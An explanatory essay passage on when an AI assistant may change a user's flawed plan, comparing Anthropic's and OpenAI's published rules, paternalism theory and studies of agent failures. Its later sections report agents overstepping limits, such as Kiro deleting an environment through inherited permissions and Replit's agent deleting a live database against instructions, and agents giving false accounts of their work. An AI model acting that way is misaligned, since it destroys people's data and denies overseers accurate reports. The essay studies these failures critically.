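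Anthropic presents these as considerations to weigh because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which can't anticipate every situation. Askell and colleagues accept, though, that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on rules, each with a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override the "root" rules. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by the product developer's, the user's, and finally defaults that the context alone can override.

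One of OpenAI's root rules requires the assistant to stay, without exception, within the scope of autonomy it has agreed with the user, even when an action outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would give much better results, the assistant has to tell the user and ask for approval. Under another root rule, the assistant should tailor its actions within the agreed scope narrowly to the objective, avoid bad surprises, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. OpenAI also compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back against a request that seems bad for the user but respects the user's final decision.

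OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this deference. If models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be making moral decisions for everyone who uses them. OpenAI also points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation. For flawed plans, this is probably the stronger reason, because an odd-looking step may have a good explanation the user never mentioned.

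Neither company seems to have changed these rules much since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August 2026 revision that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but they list no change to the scope of autonomy. In late November 2026, the preface by Askell and colleagues on Anthropic's website was still nearly identical to the January version.

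### The migration plan under both sets of rules

Whether the assistant may reorder the steps depends on what the owner asked for. If the owner asked it to make the plan safe, moving the early deletion is part of the job. If the owner only asked it to turn the five steps into commands, the assistant should point out the early deletion but would need a reason to change the order.

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply here. Under them, the assistant should disregard an instruction it suspects is a mistake, which might allow it to move D without asking, but it should also lean towards asking before any potentially damaging action when the user may have made a mistake. Running the deletion could do a lot of damage. Writing the commands in a safer order does almost no harm if the owner will read them first and can move one line back. An assistant could therefore reasonably return a reordered draft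 with a clear note, but it should ask before running one.

In the closest example in OpenAI's document, a user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant warns that mistakes could be hard to undo, offers to archive the promotional emails instead, and asks if that sounds good. With the migration, the assistant would warn about step 2, offer to delete the table last, and wait for an answer.

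OpenAI also lists backing up data as a way to prepare for irreversible steps. An assistant that is already running the migration may therefore have better grounds for adding a backup than for moving the deletion, even though only the backup adds a step. But a backup stores customers' details in another place, which the owner may not have agreed to.

Either way, the assistant has to disclose the change. OpenAI wants its models to communicate side effects and document their actions, and Askell and colleagues include honesty among Claude's core values. An assistant that presented the new order as the owner's own would meet neither standard.

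If the owner reads the warning and replies, "Run it in my order," and nobody else stands to lose anything, both sets of rules favour using the owner's order. OpenAI tells its models never to refuse a request unless its rules require it, and Askell and colleagues don't treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. However, their example of respecting the user's wishes is a bug fix, which a programmer can usually undo. Before a permanent deletion, it seems reasonable for the assistant to ask one further, specific question, such as whether the owner has another copy. The assistant shouldn't agree to the owner's order and then use a different one.

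The rule against exceptions is awkward for the script that runs while the owner sleeps. If the owner asked the assistant to watch the script, pausing it is presumably within the agreed scope. An assistant that noticed the failed export while doing another job might not have that authority, even in an emergency that would otherwise justify a takeover. The owner can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand that the assistant may pause the script if a check fails.

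### How the user's role changes what counts as an edit

The five roles that Feng and colleagues describe also determine who can change a plan and how. Applied to the migration, they look like this:

| Owner's role | Who makes the plan | How the owner can change it | What the assistant does about step D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The owner | Directly, at any time | Suggests moving it and waits |
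| Collaborator | Both | Directly, at any time | Moves it in a shared draft |
| Consultant | The assistant | By asking the assistant to revise it | Moves it and asks for feedback |
| Approver | The assistant | Mainly by refusing actions that need approval | Moves it and shows the owner the new plan |
| Observer | The assistant | Not at all, except by switching the assistant off | Moves it and records this in a log |

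Moving D without asking is a takeover if the owner is an operator, but ordinary delegated work if the owner has agreed to be an approver. An owner who types out five steps probably thinks of themselves as an operator, while the developer may have built the product for approvers. OpenAI accepts that a product's design can set the scope of autonomy, as when a user selects an option that applies code changes automatically. But selecting the option gives the assistant authority only if the user understands what it does.

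The approver's role also depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues note that it may not do so reliably. If the assistant classes the deletion as routine cleanup, the owner never gets the chance to refuse it. Before the work starts, the owner could list the actions that need approval, which would help provided that the owner knows which ones are dangerous.

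Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. An outside body would test the agent before issuing one, and the developer would need to renew it after changing the agent's tools. A certificate could confirm that an assistant consults its user, but not that the user is happy with that role.

### Interfering with means and with ends

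Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good, without their consent. *Soft paternalism* permits this only when the person doesn't understand what they are doing or isn't choosing freely, or for just long enough to find out whether that is the case. *Hard paternalism* also permits it when the choice is informed and free.

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only possibly dangerous, he thought the bystander should just warn them, because only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking.

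An owner who wrongly thinks the backups will survive the deletion is much like the person on the bridge, except that the assistant usually has time to warn the owner. Soft paternalism therefore supports telling the owner that the backups won't survive, and perhaps holding the deletion until they reply. If the owner understands the danger and still wants to delete the table, only hard paternalism would justify stopping them for their own sake.

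OpenAI's rule gives the assistant even less freedom than soft paternalism does, because it forbids going beyond the agreed scope even when the user is plainly mistaken. The main argument for the rule is that an assistant can't reliably tell a mistaken user from one with unusual reasons. If it could make exceptions whenever it felt sure, it would sometimes make them when it was wrong. The argument against the rule is that some users will suffer losses that a correct intervention would have prevented. Since the user can usually answer a question and can widen the scope in advance, the strict rule seems reasonable for most plans.

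The philosopher Gerald Dworkin distinguishes interfering with the means people choose from interfering with their ends. Moving D changes only the means, assuming the owner wants the orders to survive. Refusing to help with the migration because the assistant thinks the owner should close the shop would interfere with an end. OpenAI wants its models to avoid the second kind of interference. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

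The distinction between means and ends is less useful when the assistant doesn't know the owner's ends, because what looks like a poor choice of means may be part of what the owner wants. The owner may have promised a customer that their details would be gone from the old server by eight o'clock, in which case moving the early deletion to the last step could break the promise. An owner who wants to learn how databases work may also prefer to do each step by hand, even though an assistant could do all five faster.

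Another common test is the *least restrictive alternative*, which means choosing the measure that limits the person's freedom least while still preventing the harm. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, Dworkin argued that a government should follow this principle even if the less restrictive measure is more expensive or inconvenient. Under this principle, an assistant should comment rather than block whenever a comment would work. If the owner won't see the comment in time, a pause that the owner can cancel may be the least restrictive measure left.

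A larger correction may restrict the plan's owner less than the smallest edit does. The owner can turn down a proposal to use live replication, but has no chance to reject a change to one step that the assistant makes without telling them.

### When a small edit respects the owner less than a refusal

A small edit keeps most of what the user wrote, but even a good one can do harm if the user doesn't know about it, because people base other decisions on their plans. Suppose the assistant silently moves the deletion to the end and starts running the plan. The owner assumes the old table is already gone and tells a colleague that the old server is free. The colleague wipes it before anyone has checked the copy, causing the loss the assistant had tried to prevent.

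Suppose the assistant openly refuses to run the deletion until the copy has passed its check, and gives the owner the command to run themselves. This is less helpful, but the owner knows what has happened and can argue, run the command, or use another tool. The open refusal therefore respects the owner's authority more than the silent edit does. That changes if only the assistant has the password to the old server, because the refusal then prevents the owner from running the deletion, and they need some other way to go ahead.

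Making a change without asking, on the assumption that the owner would agree, makes more sense when the change is trivial or when nobody can reach the owner. Few people want an assistant to ask before correcting a misspelt file name in a comment. But the assistant's guess about what the owner would accept can be wrong for the same reasons as its judgement of the plan, and answering a question about the deletion takes the owner only a few seconds.

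A small edit can also change the goal. If the assistant replaces "delete the old table" with "archive the old table", it changes one word but keeps custom
details that the owner may have promised not to keep. Removing "probably" from a sentence may improve an essay's flow, but it turns the writer's guess into a firm claim. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Asian student at MIT who asked an image tool to make a headshot look more professional. The tool lightened the student's skin and made their eyes blue.

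The assistant should therefore decide which edits to mention by what they could affect, not by how many words they change. For the migration, a useful note would be: "I moved the deletion from step 2 to the end, because nobody will have checked the copy by then. You can move it back." The owner can understand that in a few seconds if the note doesn't also list eleven spelling corrections. OpenAI similarly warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically.

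### When the loss falls on other people

An assistant that protects the customers whose orders are in the table isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't interfering for the owner's own good. Mill treated harm to others as a legitimate reason to limit someone's freedom, so the owner's insistence on the dangerous plan doesn't settle the matter.

This doesn't mean the assistant may take over on the customers' behalf. OpenAI forbids its models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality, which rules out whistleblowing and vigilantism. It also requires them to minimise disruption to people who aren't users, so a model would have good reason to warn the owner and suggest a backup. But OpenAI's root rules mostly concern much worse outcomes, such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. If losing the orders would break no law, OpenAI's model would probably still follow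 the owner's instructions.

Claude might be more willing to decline, because Askell and colleagues ask it to weigh third parties' interests and generally rank ethical behaviour above helpfulness. They leave Claude to judge how much the lost orders matter. That could reasonably depend on whether the shop can recover them from payment records or whether customers would lose money.

Declining to run the deletion also requires less authority than changing the plan, because the assistant decides only what it will do itself. If it secretly kept the table or wrote to the customers, it would be making decisions that belong to the owner. When the risk to other people is moderate, openly refusing to do the dangerous step seems to be about as far as an assistant should go.

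Sometimes the user lacks the authority to approve the plan. Wang and colleagues describe how an engineer assigned a bug to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, in December 2025, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. Changes to the live system normally required two people to sign off, but those permissions let the agent bypass that requirement. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's consent could not have been enough, because the company had deliberately given the decision to two people. Similarly, an assistant working for one of the shop's employees may need to check that the employee is allowed to delete the orders.

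An agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do. The user had no authority to give up that member's place, and when asked to undo the removal, the agent reported that it couldn't restore it.

### What users report agents doing

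Two studies from late 2026 collected reports of agents that went beyond their authority. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work, leaving out cases where an agent simply wasn't capable enough. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, including these:

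| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Planned unexpected or unnecessary work | 117 | 1.8% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its role, such as editing when asked only for advice | 52 | 0.8% |

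One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." This is an example of the unannounced edit, although the agents in such reports may have been departing from their own plans rather than correcting a user's. The category also doesn't distinguish harmful departures from those that fixed a fault.

Reddit reports of agents failing to ask outnumber reports of needless questions by more than three to one. People are much more likely to post about a lost file than an unnecessary question, so this ratio doesn't show that agents ask too rarely. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5.

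The failures that participants considered most serious, including taking consequential steps without asking, tended to be the ones they thought were hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and many worked in software, so the exact scores don't mean much. The pattern still makes sense, because users can see an unnecessary question immediately but may not discover an unapproved change for weeks.

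Disclosure helps only if it is accurate. In 679 of the Reddit reports, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One survey participant now checks a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code before accepting an agent's work, instead of trusting its summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software provide its own evidence of what happened, such as screenshots. The shop owner would be safer with an automatic record of the commands that ran than with the assistant's description of them.

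Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, taken from two public databases. The most common failure, in 261 of them, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 91 of these, the agent was leading the work. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another 44 incidents, an agent used permission granted for one purpose in broader activities, as Kiro did.

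Both sets of counts have serious limits. About 46% of the Reddit posts that reported failures came from a community devoted to Claude, so they can't show whether Claude oversteps more than other assistants. The language model that labelled the posts also missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. Wang and colleagues' databases overrepresent severe, public cases, and a check of the records they hadn't selected suggests that their search missed more than 200 relevant incidents. Neither study counted the tasks that went well, so these counts can't show how often agents exceed their authority or whether the developers' rules have made this less common.

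Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of failures reported on Reddit in which agents ignored instructions, departed from plans or planned badly fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. Models may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if users complained more about other problems, such as agents that keep running without making progress.

The reports show that models don't always follow published rules. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it usually writes its rules for how it expects models to behave up to three months later. Training can also lag behind the rules, fail to cover unusual situations, or teach a model something its developers didn't intend.

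A user's own instructions can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the founder had told the agent not to make any changes. They argue that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as one more request to weigh, not as a limit it can't cross. The shop owner could set a firmer limit by giving the assistant an account that can read the old table but not delete it. Once the new copy has passed its check, the owner can delete the old table themselves or give the assistant permission to do it.
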